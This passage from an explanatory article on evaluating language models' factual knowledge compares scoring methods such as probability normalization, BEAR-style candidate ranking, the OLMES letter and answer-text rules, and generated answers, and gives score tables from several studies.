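| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
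| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction raises the score by almost 25 points on OpenBookQA and lowers it by 10 on ARC-Easy. The column without the question suggests why. On OpenBookQA, the most common-sounding option is right only 10.6% of the time, so removing the preference for common strings helps. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, that preference beats chance by more than on any other benchmark in the table, so the correction removes useful information.

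An answer's general probability can be a legitimate clue, because common answers are often right in ordinary life. Test writers sometimes remove that link by choosing tempting wrong options. Whether the correction makes a model look more knowledgeable therefore depends partly on the test's design. When comparing two models, the correction also favors the one whose preference for common wordings had lowered its score more.

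Some tests avoid the problem by scoring the same string after each option. PMI is symmetric, so the option that makes the question most probable is also the one with the highest PMI. Holtzman and colleagues scored one fixed sentence after different options on COPA, and all the scoring methods then did well. In the Canberra example, an evaluator could compare the probability of " is the capital of Australia." after "Canberra" and after "Sydney". The scored strings are identical, so neither their length nor their wording favours an option. This works only when the question still makes sense with the answer first.

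### Ranking candidates within each model

If the format term differs between models for reasons unrelated to the fact, an evaluator can leave it out by comparing the models' choices instead of their probabilities. Each model ranks the same candidates using its own scores, so G's and H's probabilities don't have to be on the same scale. The evaluator then counts how often each model ranks the right candidate first.

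*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) tests factual knowledge on this principle. It turns each candidate answer into a full statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala." and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu." The model's answer is the statement to which it assigns the highest log probability. Because statements like these end with a full stop, the score also covers the end of the answer, so a short answer gets no credit for longer ones that begin the same way.

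BEAR has 7,731 questions about 60 kinds of relation, with about 23 candidate answers for most of them. Candidates can have any number of tokens. LAMA's restriction to single tokens would have excluded 88% of 194 country names for RoBERTa, one of the models that Wiland and colleagues tested. In BEAR, each candidate for a relation is also correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. In LAMA, "Antarctica" was the right answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on.

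The researchers add up the tokens' log probabilities instead of averaging them. Averaging usually gave lower accuracy, which they say is because it favors answers with more tokens.

The design also covers masked models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next token. BEAR hides each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. This sum isn't the log probability of the statement, so comparing its size with GPT-2's score isn't meaningful, but it can still be used to rank statements within BERT.

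Wiland and colleagues tested 22 models. These are some of their scores, averaged over three phrasings of every question:

| Model | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 66.9% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 65.4% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 63.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 62.4% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 51.5% |
| OPT | 30 billion | 47.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 26.2% |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 19.9% |
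| Guessing | – | 4.7% |

The large gaps, such as the one between Mistral and an OPT model four times its size, are convincing, but the small ones are not. For example, the seven-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Llama 2 are 1.3 points apart, and each score has a reported uncertainty of 1.3 points from the phrasing alone.

#### What a ranking leaves out

The result depends on the distractors, the wrong candidates that the test offers. G fails when the alternative to Canberra is Sydney, at 0.35, but succeeds when it is Melbourne, at 0.15. Giving every model the same candidates can still be unfair, since different models can rank different wrong answers above the correct one. If the list includes G's wrong answer but not H's, only G loses points, although both models make the same kind of error.

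HellaSwag shows how distractors can change what a test measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passage that the endings are supposed to continue, the *TokEval* models still chose the right ending 31% of the time, compared with 36% when the passage was included. Guessing would give 25%, so about half of the models' advantage over guessing came from something in the endings themselves.

Length and popularity can also affect the ranking. A sum of log probabilities tends to favour short candidates, such as "Thimphu" over "Bandar Seri Begawan". If the name comes first in the statement, the sum also includes the probability of starting a sentence with that name, which favours famous places. Making each candidate correct equally often keeps these preferences from raising a model's score, but they still cause errors on individual questions.

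A model's accuracy can also depend on how a prompt is phrased. BERT-base's accuracy on one relation about capitals fell by about 80% when the researchers replaced "The capital of" with a phrase about a "governmental seat". Llama 2 showed no such drop. The researchers suggest that this is because BERT learned mostly from Wikipedia and saw less variety in writing style. The facts in BEAR are also about entities with well-read Wikipedia pages, which may favour models trained on Wikipedia.

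Finally, a ranking doesn't show how strongly the model prefers its choice. H would get the same credit for 0.51 against 0.49 as for 0.99 against 0.01. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) builds on BEAR to recover some of this information by testing calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

Other recent work uses BEAR to separate what a model learned from what it had a chance to learn. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) relates the model's answers to how often each fact appears in its training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) trains a model on English Wikipedia and counts only facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training text. Two models can have equal scores even if one needed far more examples to learn the same facts. An evaluator can't check this without the training data, which the developers of many released models don't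 provide.

### Answer letters and the OLMES rules

Scoring option letters removes the effect of length and most of the competition between wordings. "Whirlpool bath" no longer competes with "Bathtub", because the model predicts only " B". But the model must also connect the letter with the option, which is a separate skill.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and found large effects of this choice. For three models they list scores in both formats, all with 25 worked examples in the prompt:

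| Model | Answer text | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 60.2% | 78.6% |

Llama 3 and the larger Llama 2 are less than a point apart with answer texts, but Llama 3 leads by 11 points with letters. The answer-text scores may hide a real difference in knowledge, because unusual wordings make even a strong model miss questions. Gu and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, got 93.7% with letters but only 69.0% with answer texts. The letter scores may also exaggerate the difference if one model handles the format better.

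Scoring a weak model by answer letters can completely hide what it knows. The researchers tested 15 models, and the eight weakest scored close to chance on ARC-Challenge with letters but above chance with answer texts. During OLMo-7B-0424's training, its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose past its answer-text score. Someone who looked only at the letter score would think the model had learned nothing about these subjects before that point.

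Developers can also train a model to answer multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which adding such questions to the training data raised scores on tests like MMLU by more than 10 points but did not change scores on TriviaQA, which has no answer options. A gain of that kind is weak evidence that the model knows more facts.

OLMES is a set of fixed rules meant to make such scores comparable. The evaluator runs each model in both formats, with the same five worked examples, and reports the better result. Each letter in the list of options has a space before it, so that the tokenizer treats it as the same token the model has to predict. For answer texts, the rules specify one normalization per benchmark:

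| Normalization | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Divide by the probability without the question | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |
| Log probability per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa |
| None | BoolQ, WinoGrande |

Gu and colleagues chose these mainly by comparing scores across their 15 models. Dividing by the answer's probability without the question worked best for every model on OpenBookQA, and the per-character score worked best for every model on HellaSwag, which agrees with the GPT-3 results. On BoolQ, where the answers are "yes" and "no", dividing by length slightly helped some models, but only because "yes" has one more letter.

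On average, these fixed rules lower accuracy by about a point or less compared with choosing the best normalization separately for each model and benchmark. But the rules are still meant to produce high accuracy, which isn't the same as measuring knowledge accurately.

Reporting each model's score in its better format is a subtler problem, because two models' scores can then come from different tests. On ARC-Challenge, StableLM2 with 1.6 billion parameters scores 50.6% using letters, and Falcon with 7 billion scores 49.7% using answer texts. The first score depends partly on the ability to match letters to options, and the second on how probability is split among different wordings of the same answer.

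Taking the better of two scores also tends to select a score that was raised by chance. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If a model were equally good in both formats and the errors were independent, its better score would be about 0.8 points too high on average, which is nearly the size of StableLM2's lead. The bias is much smaller for a model that clearly does better in one format, so comparing models doesn't cancel it out.

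### Letting the model write its answer

Some recent tests across model families score generated text instead of answer probabilities. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 1,742 facts in five languages. Each model gets three examples and generates up to ten tokens. The answer counts as correct if the output begins with the expected string.

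This method needs no candidates, so distractors can't affect the result. The examples also show the model what kind of answer to give, which should reduce the format penalty that hurt H. But a correct answer in another wording still counts as wrong, and a single output doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different answer. Greedy decoding can also produce an answer that isn't the model's most probable string, as it did for model B.

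*Beyond Questions* (2026) replaces fixed questions with open-ended prompts. Its benchmark, BeQu, prompts models for information about 10,000 entities and checks their statements against a reference corpus. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the corpus supports, and recall is the share of the reference knowledge that the model's output covers. A model gets credit for a fact in any wording that the checker recognizes. However, recall can be low either because the model never learned the facts or because it didn't mention them.
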